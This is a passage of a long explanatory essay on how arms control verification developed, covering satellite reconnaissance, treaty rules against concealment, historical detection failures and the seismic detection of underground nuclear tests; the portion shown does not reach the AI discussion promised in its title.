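# How verification capability changed over decades of nuclear, chemical and biological arms control, and what that suggests for AI

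## What verification is and what inspectors had in 1960

Arms control agreements limit or ban weapons, and verification is how each state that signs them checks whether the others are complying. It took its modern form during the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union accepted limits first on nuclear testing and then on missiles, although neither trusted the other. It later spread to treaties with well over a hundred members, which cover chemical weapons, civilian nuclear plants and nuclear tests anywhere on Earth. The methods range from satellites and seismometers, which record ground motion, to inspectors measuring a missile by hand. They have changed greatly since 1960, though not all in the same direction.

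### Gathering information and judging it

Monitoring means gathering information about what a state is doing, and verification means judging from that information whether the state is keeping the agreement. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, uses "verification" for both the gathering and the judging, while Ifft (2014), in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, describes it as a judgement that governments make at the political level. The narrower sense is more useful here because gathering and judging fail in different ways. A seismometer can miss an explosion, but a government can also have a perfect record of one and still decline to call it a violation.

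The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 gives the two jobs to different bodies. Its data centre in Vienna collects signals from a worldwide sensor network, works out where and when each event happened, and offers states technical advice. *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (National Academy of Sciences, 2002) explains that each member state decides what the event was and who caused it.

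Monitors look for signatures, the observable traces an activity leaves. An underground nuclear explosion sends out seismic waves. A stored warhead emits little that a distant sensor could detect, but its owner will probably protect it with special security arrangements, which Ifft gives as an example of a signature.

A detection threshold is the smallest event or quantity that a system finds with a stated probability. The probability matters as much as the size. Suppose a store holds 100 bundles of reactor fuel and its owner has replaced some of them with dummies, a trick that the IAEA (the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants) lists among the known methods of concealment. An inspector picks bundles at random and applies a test that always exposes a dummy. With N bundles in the store, r dummies among them and n tests, the chance of finding at least one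 dummy is

$$P = 1 - \binom{N-r}{n}\Big/\binom{N}{n}$$

Seven tests have a 7 per cent chance of finding a lone dummy, a 49 per cent chance of finding at least one of nine, and a 53 per cent chance of finding at least one of ten. If the inspector's agency accepts even odds, its threshold in this store is ten bundles. If it wants a 90 per cent chance, the threshold rises to 28 with the same seven tests. A stated threshold is therefore incomplete without its probability of detection.

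A false alarm is an innocent event that someone takes for a violation. An event that can cause one is a small earthquake like the one that shook the floor of the Kara Sea in August 1997, near Russia's former nuclear test site on Novaya Zemlya. According to the National Academy of Sciences, it needed special attention before analysts could interpret it. Events like this are rare, but seismic events in general are common. The forerunner of the Vienna data centre listed about 100,000 of them in its first five years. A method that wrongly flagged one in a hundred would have produced about a thousand suspected explosions over those five years, or nearly four a week, almost all of them earthquakes.

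National technical means are a state's own satellites and remote sensors, which it uses without entering the other state's territory. Photographing a missile base by satellite is the standard example. The phrase is partly a euphemism. UNIDIR notes that it can refer to every source a state has, including intelligence services, and that negotiators have tended to avoid defining it. Treaties that permit national technical means often require that their use accord with international law, a condition meant to rule out espionage.

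An on-site inspection is a visit by foreign or international inspectors to a place on the inspected state's territory. For example, a team might walk through a closed missile base to check that the missiles are gone. In a challenge inspection, one party demands such a visit to a place it suspects, whether or not the other side has listed it. States have rarely used this right.

Most inspections start from a declaration, a state's own statement of what it holds and where. A plant might report how many kilograms of plutonium it has in a vault, and inspectors then weigh and measure what is there. This turns an open-ended search into a comparison. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, any banned missile outside the listed locations was a violation, whatever its stated purpose. But a declaration can be correct about everything it lists and still be incomplete. Mayhew, Bernstein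 and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, distinguish correctness from completeness, and completeness is much harder to establish. Ifft ranks the search for undeclared items among the most difficult jobs in the field.

### The agreements

The table gives the year in which each agreement was signed or opened for signature. "Own means" stands for national technical means.

| Agreement | What it banned or limited | What checking it allowed |
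|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water | Own means only |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Nuclear weapons in states that did not yet have them | Declarations to the IAEA; inspections, measurements, seals and cameras, at first mainly at declared plants |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons | No verification system; later, exchanges of information to build confidence |
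| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Missile defences: two sites a side, later one, with up to 100 interceptors each | Own means only; neither side may interfere with the other's |
| SALT I, 1972 | Number of launchers for long-range land-based and submarine missiles | As for the ABM Treaty |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 | Underground tests above 150 kilotons (kt), the energy of 150,000 tonnes of TNT | Own means and exchanges of data; from 1990, measurements at the other side's test site |
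| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Own means, declarations, short-notice inspections and a permanent watch at one missile plant a side, for 13 years |
| START I, 1991 | 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads a side | Own means, declarations, 11 types of inspection, missile flight-test data, a watch at plants for mobile missiles |
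| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | All chemical weapons, existing stocks included | Declarations, routine inspections, challenge inspections, investigations of alleged use |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | All nuclear explosions | Worldwide sensor network, already running; on-site inspections only once the treaty is in force, which it is not |
| New START, 2010 (expired 5 February 2026) | 1,550 deployed long-range warheads a side | Own means, declarations, notifications, up to 18 inspections a year |

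Some of these agreements were much easier to verify than others, often because of the terms of the ban rather than the instruments available. Finding a single weapon proves a violation of a total ban, but verifying a limit of a thousand requires counting them. UNIDIR reports that this encouraged the INF negotiators to ban the whole class of missile instead of letting each side keep a few.

### The position in 1960

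Almost none of this machinery existed in 1960. A United Nations commission had begun debating in 1946 where nuclear inspectors could go and what they could measure, but it stopped functioning in 1949, when the Soviet Union became the second nuclear power. The IAEA was founded in 1957 but had no safeguards system (rules for inspecting civilian plants) until 1961. In 1960, no agreement gave foreign inspectors the right to enter Soviet territory and look for weapons.

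Aircraft carrying air filters had the best record of any verification tool. A nuclear explosion above ground throws up radioactive debris, which the wind carries across borders and a filter can catch over the open sea. American aircraft on routine sampling flights over the Pacific detected the first Soviet test, of late August 1949, which officials in Washington had not expected. President Truman announced it on 23 September. Over the next decade the United States expanded this sampling system, added detectors for infrasound (sound too low for people to hear), and set up a first network of seismic stations to detect the underground tests it expected.

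To see inside the Soviet Union, the United States had the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane from a reconnaissance programme that the CIA's own history dates to 1954. It made few flights over Soviet territory. Each one violated Soviet airspace, so no treaty could have relied on them. The flights ended when a Soviet missile brought down a U-2 on 1 May 1960, a few months before a CORONA satellite first returned film from orbit.

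Seismology was in a worse state. Only a few tens of institutions kept seismic records, usually on paper that few outsiders saw. Their instruments covered a narrow band of frequencies and could not record both strong and weak signals. A typical station recorded on a drum that turned at a millimetre a second or less, which was adequate for timing the waves of a large earthquake but of little use for the faint, quick signal of an explosion of a few kilotons. A National Academies account of VELA Uniform, the American research programme on detecting underground tests, describes the earlier science as "relatively primitive" and dependent on a handful of dedicated workers.

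That same year, the United States began to remedy this with a worldwide network of identical seismographs. Soviet and Western experts had met in Geneva in 1958 and 1959 and failed to agree on what such instruments could detect. The United States installed the first of the network's instruments in 1961. According to *Seismograph Diplomacy*, it presented the network to the host countries as an advance in basic seismology and did not disclose its full surveillance purpose.

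These limits largely explain the Limited Test Ban Treaty. Washington and Moscow first discussed a ban on all tests but could not agree on the number of on-site inspections. They settled for a ban in the air, in space and under water, where their own sensors were enough to detect tests. Underground testing stayed legal as long as the debris stayed inside the testing country. Time's *Seismology* reported that Moscow found inspections politically unacceptable and that seismographs could not reliably tell a small test from an earthquake.

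### Four yardsticks

We can compare an air filter of 1949 with a chemical inspector of the 1990s on four measures: the smallest violation each can detect, how long detection takes, how confidently we can tell a violation from innocent activity, and how much access the inspected state allows.

The smallest violation is measured in whatever unit suits the task, such as kilotons, missiles or kilograms. For nuclear material, the IAEA uses a "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out that a state could make a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

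Time matters because detecting a violation after the weapon is ready may be of little use. The IAEA estimates that a state with its workshops prepared could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in seven to ten days. Plutonium in spent reactor fuel would take one to three months, and low-enriched uranium three to twelve months. Inspections every three months might therefore be frequent enough for low-enriched uranium but far too infrequent for plutonium metal. UNIDIR combines size and time in a single test, under which a verification system should have a reasonable chance of finding a militarily significant violation in time for the other parties to act.

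Confidence covers both missed violations and false alarms, and improving the first measure tends to reduce it. Small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, so a network that lowers its threshold to detect smaller explosions also detects many more earthquakes that somebody must identify.

Access covers where inspectors may go, how much notice they must give, what they may measure, and where instruments may be installed. The National Academy of Sciences judged it nearly impossible for the United States to install its own monitoring stations in some of the countries that concern it most, whereas an international network can often place stations there.

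In 1960, monitors could detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere within weeks, with good confidence and without any access. But they might miss an underground test of a few kilotons, and if they did detect one, they could not be sure what it was.

A monitoring state can improve on the first three yardsticks mostly by itself. It can build better satellites, quieter seismometers and faster computers, and it keeps what it learns from one decade to the next. But it has to negotiate access with the state it is monitoring, which usually demands the same access in return and can let the arrangement lapse when relations sour. The test-ban network, for example, has working sensors, but its inspectors have no right to visit any site because the treaty has never entered into force.

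Better instruments can make access harder to get. A host that would let inspectors look at a sealed canister may object to a scanner that shows how the missile inside is built. The INF Treaty allowed inspectors to X-ray missile canisters, but only at a resolution that would not reveal sensitive design details.

Losing access to a site does less harm to verification when activity there produces a signal that can be detected from outside. Seismic waves cross borders, so a good enough monitoring network can at least partly make up for a closed test site. Warheads on a missile produce no signal detectable from a comparable distance. The National Academies, in *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2021), point out that outside observation cannot always determine whether a missile that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead is carrying a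 nuclear one. Under New START, inspectors could visit a base and check the number of warheads on a deployed missile. No treaty has given them that right since February 2026, and better satellite images do not replace those inspections.

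## Watching sites and counting weapons from orbit

A satellite can find a missile silo, measure it, and photograph it again a month later, but it cannot count the warheads on the missile inside. By 1972 the United States trusted such pictures enough to sign treaties that depended on them. Analysts first search a wide area, then look closely at anything suspicious, identify it, count how many there are, and compare images over time. No early camera was good at both searching and looking closely, so the United States flew a different kind of satellite for each.

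### Searching, and the missile gap

CORONA satellites searched for sites from 1960 to 1972. They sent their film down in capsules on parachutes, which aircraft caught in mid-air. According to *CORONA* (McDonald, 1995), the first successful mission covered more than 1.65 million square miles of Soviet territory, roughly a fifth of the country. All the U-2 flights together had covered about one million. The pictures were crude, with a resolution (the distance two objects must be apart to show up as two) of 25 to 40 feet (8 to 12 m). An analyst could recognise a bomber base by its runway but could learn little about the bombers. Clouds also hid about half the ground on most missions.

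Even crude pictures could help show how many intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) the Soviet Union had, which was the most urgent question of the day. In the late 1950s many American officials believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in ICBMs, although the United States was in fact ahead. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged their belief by announcing mass production. In June 1961 the main American intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at 50 to 100 ICBMs. The Air Force disagreed and estimated "at least 120", while the Army and Navy estimated "a few". By 21 September the main estimate had fallen to between 10 and 25 launchers.

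Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, describe the difficulty as proving a negative, because only pictures of every possible launch site could show that there were no more missiles. Ruling out a small force does require near-complete coverage, but ruling out a large one takes much less. Suppose clear photographs cover half the places where missile complexes could be, and the complexes are scattered at random. The chance of missing all of them is one in four if there are two, but about one in a million if there are twenty. Partial coverage could therefore end the fear of a huge Soviet force well before anyone knew the exact size of the real one.

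McDonald holds that CORONA had exposed the missile gap as an illusion before the American election of November 1960. This seems too early, since most of the intelligence agencies were still estimating 50 to 100 Soviet missiles seven months later. Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, also helped expose the gap by reporting in the spring of 1961 that Khrushchev was bluffing. His report did not settle the matter, but it made photographs that showed no missiles easier to believe. Satellite photographs from that June and July then led the agencies to lower their estimates, because they revealed two ICBM complexes and ruled out other suspected sites.

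Analysts usually concentrate their search on the likeliest places. Early Soviet missiles were too big to move far except by rail, and a U-2 found the main ICBM test range in 1957 by searching along a railway in Kazakhstan. Tearline's *A Geospatial Strategy to Locate Future Chinese ICBM Silo Fields* applies the same reasoning to China, using the terrain and location of known silo fields to map other regions that would suit rapid construction. The weakness of this approach is that an opponent who knows the search criteria can build somewhere less convenient.

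HEXAGON replaced CORONA as the search satellite in 1971. A single frame could cover an area about 555 km by 31 km, and missions lasted nearly 130 days on average. *Looking Closer and Looking Broader* (McDonald and Widlake, 2012) reports that HEXAGON returned cloud-free pictures of about 80 per cent of its main target area in the Soviet Union, China and their allies. SpaceFromSpace's *Declassified satellite programs* gives its best resolution as about 2 feet (0.6 m). Analysts could now search most of a continent in the sort of detail that had recently required aiming a satellite at one site.

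### Looking closely and identifying

GAMBIT, the satellite used to photograph individual sites, flew from 1963 to 1984 with two successive cameras, the KH-7 and the KH-8. The KH-7's resolution improved from about four feet to two, and Air & Space Forces Magazine puts the KH-8's at around six inches (15 cm). This detail came with a narrow view. The KH-7 photographed a strip only 14 miles wide, and its operators had little time to turn it towards anything off to the side. When the White House asked for a picture of Cairo airport on 5 June 1967, the first day of the Six-Day War, the general in charge replied that the airport would have to be 150 miles further north and 200 miles further east.

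Analysts identify objects in satellite pictures mostly by measuring them. With KH-7 pictures they could tell swept-wing aircraft from straight-winged ones and estimate a missile's range from its dimensions. They could also see whether Soviet crews were pouring a silo's concrete on site or assembling the silo from prefabricated parts, which helped them judge how much blast it could withstand. HEXAGON's orbit kept the sun at the same angle on each pass over a site, so analysts could work out an object's height from its shadow and notice new shadows.

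The same method still works. The Federation of American Scientists' *China’s Expanding Missile Training Area* cites a Pentagon report on new silos at a Chinese training site. The silos were too small for the DF-5, an older Chinese ICBM, but their size did not show whether China intended them for the newer DF-41 or a smaller missile.

Arms control also changed how analysts graded images. Until the 1970s they rated each image excellent, good, fair or poor, which did not show whether it could support a treaty judgement. A team working on the SALT agreements began developing a new scale, which the intelligence agencies adopted in 1974. It runs from 0 to 9 and grades an image by what an analyst can learn from it, regardless of which camera took it.

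### Counting and comparing

SALT I limited launchers, meaning silos on land and tubes in submarines. It froze the United States at 1,054 ICBM launchers and the Soviet Union at about 1,600. Negotiators chose launchers largely because satellites could count them. A silo takes many months to dig, cannot move, and has to be large enough for its missile. Spare missiles could be moved and kept in warehouses, where satellites could not see them, and SALT I did not count them.

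McDonald and Widlake, writing for the agency that flew the satellites, report that HEXAGON found new ICBM sites and recorded the dismantling of old missiles, while GAMBIT showed whether a launcher held a newer type of missile. Richard Helms, who ran the CIA, apparently worried at the time that the Soviet Union would stage fake scenes for the cameras. But any fake would have had to survive repeated photography from both systems, and hiding a single silo would not have changed the nuclear balance much.

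Comparing images taken over time often helps identify a site more than a sharper picture does. In June 1961, CORONA photographed the first known deployed Soviet ICBM complex at Yurya, 500 miles east of Moscow. Some parts were plainly launch sites, but others showed only early signs of what would be built. Pictures from June 1962 showed launch pads for the new SS-7 ICBM. The resolution had improved, but the year of construction between the pictures probably helped more with identification.

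Private researchers used the same technique sixty years later. In June 2021 Decker Eveleth and Jeffrey Lewis, analysts at a Californian research centre, announced that China was building a field of 120 silos near Yumen, in its western desert. Lendon reported for CNN that they had compared new pictures from the company Planet with others taken over the previous four months. The silos lay under temporary shelters, about 3 km apart, across some 700 square miles. Within weeks other researchers had found two more fields. The Arms Control Association's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* reports 110 silos near Hami and at least 29 at Hanggin Banner.

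These discoveries were fast but not immediate. The researchers first thought that construction at Yumen had begun after February 2021, but Arms Control Wonk (2021) acknowledges that they had overlooked work visible in pictures from March 2020. The field had been visible for about 15 months before anyone outside government noticed it, although most of the building took place in the last few months. The Pentagon may have known earlier. The Anchorage Daily News' *China is building more than 100 new missile silos* (2021) reports that the admiral commanding American nuclear forces warned Congress of a "breathtaking expansion" in April 2021. Outsiders could not see what was under the shelters, and China neither confirmed nor denied that the holes were for missiles, as the Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction* noted. A silo count therefore gives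 the maximum number of silo-based missiles but does not show how many silos are full.

### Why the pictures stopped getting sharper

Resolution improved more than fifty-fold in the 1960s and has barely improved since, mainly because of physics. Light that passes through a finite opening spreads out, so a camera records even a perfect point as a small disc. Two points on the ground merge once they are closer together than about

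$$d = 1.22\,\frac{\lambda h}{D}$$

where λ is the wavelength of the light, h the satellite's altitude and D the diameter of its mirror. For green light λ is about 550 billionths of a metre. WorldView-3, a commercial satellite of 2014, has a 1.1 m mirror and orbits at 617 km, which gives a limit of 0.38 m. Its operator advertises 0.31 m, but that is the spacing of the pixels on the ground, which can be finer than the detail the mirror resolves.

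The KH-8 camera of 1966 had an aperture of 43½ inches (1.1 m). The formula gives a resolution limit of 0.10 m from 160 km, and the camera's reported resolution of six inches (0.15 m) was not far above that. CORONA was much further from its limit. Its last camera had a lens about 17 cm across, which should have resolved 0.57 m from 148 km but managed about 1.8 m in practice. Engineers could therefore keep improving CORONA with finer film and better control of temperature and vibration, but little improvement of that kind was left by the end of GAMBIT.

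The remaining ways to sharpen a picture are to enlarge the mirror, which requires a larger rocket, or to fly lower, where the atmosphere causes more drag. The KH-7 often used up the fuel that kept it in orbit before it used up its film. One KH-8 mission went down to 117 km, where the resolution limit is about 0.07 m, but no satellite can stay that low for long.

KENNEN, also known as the KH-11, instead recorded images electronically and sent them through a relay satellite to a ground station near Washington. The United States launched the first one on 19 December 1976 and declared it operational a month later. According to The Space Review, the officials who first briefed President Carter on it could show him pictures of his inauguration taken the day before. The spacecraft is about the size of the Hubble Space Telescope. If its mirror also matches Hubble's, at 2.4 m, it would resolve details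 about 0.08 m across from 300 km. That is hardly sharper than a KH-8, but a satellite at 300 km can work for years instead of weeks.

KENNEN mainly improved speed. The Space Review's *The long road to near-real-time satellite reconnaissance* gives the standard example of why this mattered. In August 1968 a CORONA satellite photographed Soviet forces preparing to invade Czechoslovakia, but the film was still in orbit when they crossed the border. The gain was smaller for SALT, because a silo that takes a year to build would still be there when the film came back.

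| System | In use | Best resolution | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORONA | 1960–72 | 12 m at first, 1.8 m by the end | Search of whole countries |
| GAMBIT | 1963–84 | 0.6 m, then about 0.15 m | Measurement of single weapons |
| HEXAGON | 1971–84 | About 0.6 m | Search in fine detail |
| Landsat | From 1972 | 80 m, later 30 m or better | Images open to the public |
| KENNEN | From 1976 | Secret | Images within minutes |
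| SPOT | From 1986 | 10 m at first | Commercial sale |
| IKONOS | 1999–2015 | About 0.8 m | Commercial images sharp enough to show vehicles |
| WorldView-3 | From 2014 | 0.31 m | Near the limit for its mirror and altitude |
| Planet's small satellites | Daily from 2017 | 3 to 4 m | Almost all land, nearly every day |
| Commercial radar | Small satellites from 2018 | About 0.2 m | Images at night and through cloud |

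### Commercial images and who controls them

The silo fields of 2021 show how little it mattered that images had not become sharper. In *PLA Likely Begins Construction of an Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Silo Site*, Lee identified the field at Hanggin Banner in pictures from Sentinel-2, a European satellite mission whose sharpest images have 10 m pixels. These are not much sharper than CORONA's first film, but Sentinel-2 passes over the same ground every five days, and anyone can download its pictures free. Lee already knew from the other fields what a silo site looks like under construction, and 10 m was enough to recognise another.

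Radar satellites send out microwaves and record the echoes, so unlike optical satellites they need neither daylight nor a clear sky. For monitoring a country as cloudy as much of the old Soviet Union, this probably matters more than another few centimetres of optical detail. A radar satellite combines echoes from many points along its path to imitate a much longer antenna, and its resolution hardly depends on altitude. *Lifting the Veil on NRO Satellite Systems and Ground Stations* (Richelson, 2012) records a single American experiment in 1964 and the first satellite of an operational series in 1988. Private companies now sell radar images too. ICEYE, a Finnish firm, launched its first satellite in 2018, and the American company Umbra has offered resolution of about 16 cm since 2023.

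By 2025 the sharpest optical satellite images regularly sold had pixels of about 0.3 m, and a customer could order several pictures of the same place on one day. In 2011 American companies could not sell images with pixels smaller than 0.5 m. The US government relaxed this limit to 0.25 m in 2014, and since 2020 its licensing rules have depended mostly on whether foreign firms already sell similar images. It has licensed a start-up, Albedo, to sell 10 cm images, and in March 2025 Albedo launched its first satellite, designed to reach that resolution by flying very low. A separate American law still restricts detailed pictures of Israel.

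A government can also cut off a customer. In March 2025 the United States suspended Ukraine's access to commercial images supplied through a US government programme, then restored it within days. Private analysts can now do much of what only two governments could do in 1975, but a company or its government may withhold the images they rely on, most likely during a crisis.

### Rules that protect the view

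Satellites can verify a treaty only if the other side does not interfere with them or hide what they are meant to observe. The 1972 ABM Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union was the first to require this, and *National Blindness & National Technical Means* (Krepon, 2010) sets out its two rules. Neither side could interfere with the other's national technical means or use "deliberate concealment measures" that impeded verification, although neither had to change its existing construction or repair practices. SALT I used the same wording, and most later nuclear treaties between the two countries repeated at least the ban on interference.

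The exception for existing practices led to disputes. In the 1970s American crews put shelters over Minuteman missile silos while they worked on them, and the Soviet Union complained that the shelters blocked its view. The United States said the shelters kept out the weather, but eventually reduced their size by about half. China has signed no such agreement, so its shelters at Yumen broke no rule.

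Most of the treaties that contained the ban on interference are no longer in force. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, the INF Treaty ended in 2019, and New START has expired. The ban now depends largely, between Washington and Moscow, on the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which renews automatically every five years unless one of them gives notice.

The most serious dispute of the period was over a Soviet radar. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards, because a radar deep inside could help to guide interceptors. Location and direction are both visible from orbit, so the rule was unusually easy to verify. In July 1983 an American satellite detected a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*, it stood ten storeys high and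 had been under construction for several years. Even at the height of American reconnaissance, a building that size could go unrecognised for a long time if nobody was looking in the right place.

Moscow replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted. But in a December 1986 note published by George Washington University, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev conceded that the antenna faced the wrong way and contradicted the treaty. The next year a private Swedish company released a satellite photograph of the site, and the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) reported that it appeared to support the American case. Moscow also stopped work and let a team from Congress film the empty rooms.

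By then the facts were hardly in doubt, but US officials still could not agree on how to respond. They had already called the radar a violation, and calling it a "material breach" could have justified leaving the treaty. The State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*, records the arguments against using that term, including that four years had passed since the discovery. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reported the Joint Chiefs of Staff's more practical objection that, if the treaty collapsed, the Soviet Union could build a national missile defence sooner than the United States could. In October 1989, six years after the satellite had found the radar, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted the violation to the Soviet parliament, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reported.

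Verifying limits on missile performance required more than photographs. During a flight test, a missile radios measurements to its designers, such as its acceleration and the moment each stage separates. The United States intercepted these signals, called telemetry, from ground stations, ships and aircraft. Acceleration and fuel flow together indicate how much weight a rocket is lifting, and the movements of its last stage can show how many warheads it is built to release. SALT II, signed in 1979 but never ratified by the United States, allowed each side one new type of ICBM. A missile counted as new if its dimensions or payload differed by more than 5 per cent from an existing type, and payload could not be measured from photographs.

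The Soviet Union began encrypting part of its telemetry in the 1970s. SALT II banned encryption that impeded verification, but did not say who would decide whether it did. The Soviet Union asked which measurements the United States needed, but the United States refused to say because the answer would have revealed what its listening stations could pick up. In 1984 the Reagan administration declared the encryption a violation, which the Soviet Union denied. START I largely ended the dispute in 1991 by banning encryption on nearly all test flights and requiring each side to hand over its recordings. Both sides thereby conceded a large amount of access that better listening stations could not have replaced.

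### What stays out of sight

Mobile missiles are much harder to count from orbit than missiles in silos. A launcher that drives at 40 km an hour for three hours could be anywhere within 120 km of its starting point, a circle of about 45,000 square kilometres. Roads and terrain narrow this down, but the launcher can park under trees or in a shed. Two pictures taken a few hours apart may show the same launcher twice or not at all. More frequent images help, as does radar at night, but neither gives a reliable total without rules about where the launchers must stay.

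A simpler obstacle is that satellites cannot photograph what is under cover. New START relied on inspectors to count the warheads under a missile's nose cone, and Iran put its Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain. Syria hid a nuclear reactor in an ordinary-looking building at al-Kibar, near the Euphrates. Construction began in the early 2000s, following a North Korean design with a distinctive outline. Builders hid that outline behind extra walls and a false roof, kept parts of the plant below ground, and left out the power lines and heavy defences that analysts expect at a nuclear site.

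American analysts had found the building and examined it closely in satellite images, but they could not tell what it was because the images showed no reactor signature. Photographs taken inside the building, which reached them from a human source in the spring of 2007, showed the reactor vessel and its fuel channels. Israel bombed the building that September, and Syria quickly cleared the ruins and put up a new structure on the site. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor.

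The failure to detect preparations for India's nuclear tests of May 1998 is more troubling, because analysts knew which site to watch. In late 1995 American satellites had detected preparations at Pokhran, India's test range, and Washington had persuaded the Indian government to stop. But the American protest showed India which signs had given it away. Clark (2021) describes how the Indians then avoided each of them. Crews worked at night and returned heavy machinery to its usual parking places before dawn, and nets covered the shafts. Washington had refused to tell Moscow which telemetry it could read because it feared that Moscow would likewise learn what to hide.

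Satellites follow predictable orbits, which made concealment easier. The Federation of American Scientists (1998) published an amateur tracker's calculation that India's first tests fell in the middle of a gap in American coverage. The next satellite able to observe the site passed about two and a half hours later. Nobody has shown that India timed the tests to fit the gap.

Concealment only partly explains why the United States failed to anticipate India's 1998 nuclear tests. *India able to evade satellites* (Diamond, 1998) reports that recent pictures had shown nothing unusual, so no analyst responsible for India was on alert when the first clear signs appeared the night before. The National Security Archive concludes that the images could have given early warning if somebody had analysed them in time. According to *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best, 1998), Admiral David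 Jeremiah, who led the official review, found that American satellites were collecting far more pictures than analysts could read. Analysts also tended to discount steps that seemed to them irrational or self-defeating, although India's new governing party had committed itself in its manifesto to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons". A modern satellite constellation would have closed the gap in coverage, but it would also have given the same analysts many more pictures to look at.

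## Detecting an underground explosion and telling it from an earthquake

American analysts missed the preparations for India's test of 11 May 1998 in their satellite images, but more than 60 seismic stations recorded the explosion. Hafemeister (2007), in *Progress in CTBT Monitoring Since its 1999 Senate Defeat*, reports that computers located it automatically within an hour. Ground motion is usually the first evidence of an underground test, because the rock hides the flash and may trap all the debris. But earthquakes also shake the ground. Each year around 60,000 reach magnitude 3 and around 7,000 reach magnitude 4, which is about the size of a one-kiloton explosion in hard rock at the American test site in Nevada.

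Analysts detect a signal above the background noise, match it with signals from the same event at other stations, locate the event, and identify it as an explosion or an earthquake. Identification proved the hardest of these steps. Doubts about it helped prevent a ban on all nuclear tests in 1963, and seismologists resolved most of those doubts within the next decade.

### From a signal to a location

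Explosions and earthquakes both send out several kinds of wave. P-waves arrive first, and they squeeze and stretch the rock along their line of travel, as sound does in air. S-waves shake the rock sideways and travel about 60 per cent as fast as P-waves. Both pass through the Earth's interior, while surface waves spread along the ground. At a distant station, a P-wave completes roughly one cycle a second, and a surface wave completes one every 20 seconds.

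P-waves are strong within about 1,000 km of their source and weak between 1,000 and 2,000 km, because a layer of slower rock deep underground spreads them out. They are strong again between 2,000 and about 9,000 km, so the United States could record Soviet tests from outside Soviet territory. Stations within about 1,600 km record regional waves, which travel through the Earth's crust and the rock just beneath it. These carry more information than distant signals, but local geology distorts them, so analysts have to study each region before they can interpret its signals.

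Wind, traffic and ocean waves keep every seismometer moving slightly, and a weak signal disappears in this noise. The usual remedy is an array, a group of seismometers that feed one recording system. A computer shifts the recordings in time until the same wave lines up on all of them, and then averages them. If each of N sensors records a signal of size s and independent noise of typical size σ, the signal in the average is still s, but the random ups and downs of the noise partly cancel and leave only σ/√N. The ratio of signal to noise becomes

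$$\frac{s}{\sigma/\sqrt{N}} = \sqrt{N}\,\frac{s}{\sigma}$$

Nine sensors therefore give a gain of three, and a hundred give a gain of ten. Each unit on a magnitude scale represents a tenfold change in the size of the wave, so a hundred ideal sensors would lower the detection threshold by one unit.

Real arrays gain less, because nearby sensors share some of their noise. If the noise at any two sensors has a correlation ρ, the gain is

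$$\sqrt{\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}}$$

which can never exceed 1/√ρ. A correlation of only 4 per cent cuts the gain from a hundred sensors from 10 to about 4.5. Kitov (2026), in *Seismic noise suppression*, describes the extreme case. A great earthquake fills the record with strong waves that are alike at every sensor, so averaging barely reduces them. Monitors can then miss smaller events for several minutes across thousands of kilometres.

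The United States paid for one of the largest arrays, in south-eastern Norway, mainly to record Soviet tests. When completed in 1970, it had 22 clusters of six short-period seismometers spread over 110 km, according to *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna. In 1976 its American sponsor cut it back to spend the money on single stations around the world. Norwegian and American scientists then designed a much smaller array, NORESS, to record the higher frequencies of regional waves. It opened in 1985 and became the model for arrays in many other countries.

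A signal detected at one station is of little use until analysts can match it with signals from other stations. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) gives an early example from RAINIER, the first fully contained underground nuclear test, which the United States fired in Nevada in September 1957. The US Atomic Energy Commission first announced that the farthest detection was 250 miles away. After scientists protested, it raised the figure to 3,700 km because of a signal in Alaska. But the Alaskan record contained many other signals of the same size that day, and nothing in it showed which came from Nevada. The problem has grown as instruments have become more sensitive. Around 2000, the test version of the Vienna data centre could not match 40 per cent or more of each day's detections with any event, mostly because the events were too small for three stations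 to record.

Three stations are normally the minimum for a useful location. Computers search for the point and time of origin that best fit the arrival times at all the stations. A single station can give a rough distance to the source, because the S-wave falls further behind the P-wave as they travel, by about one second for every 10 to 12 km.

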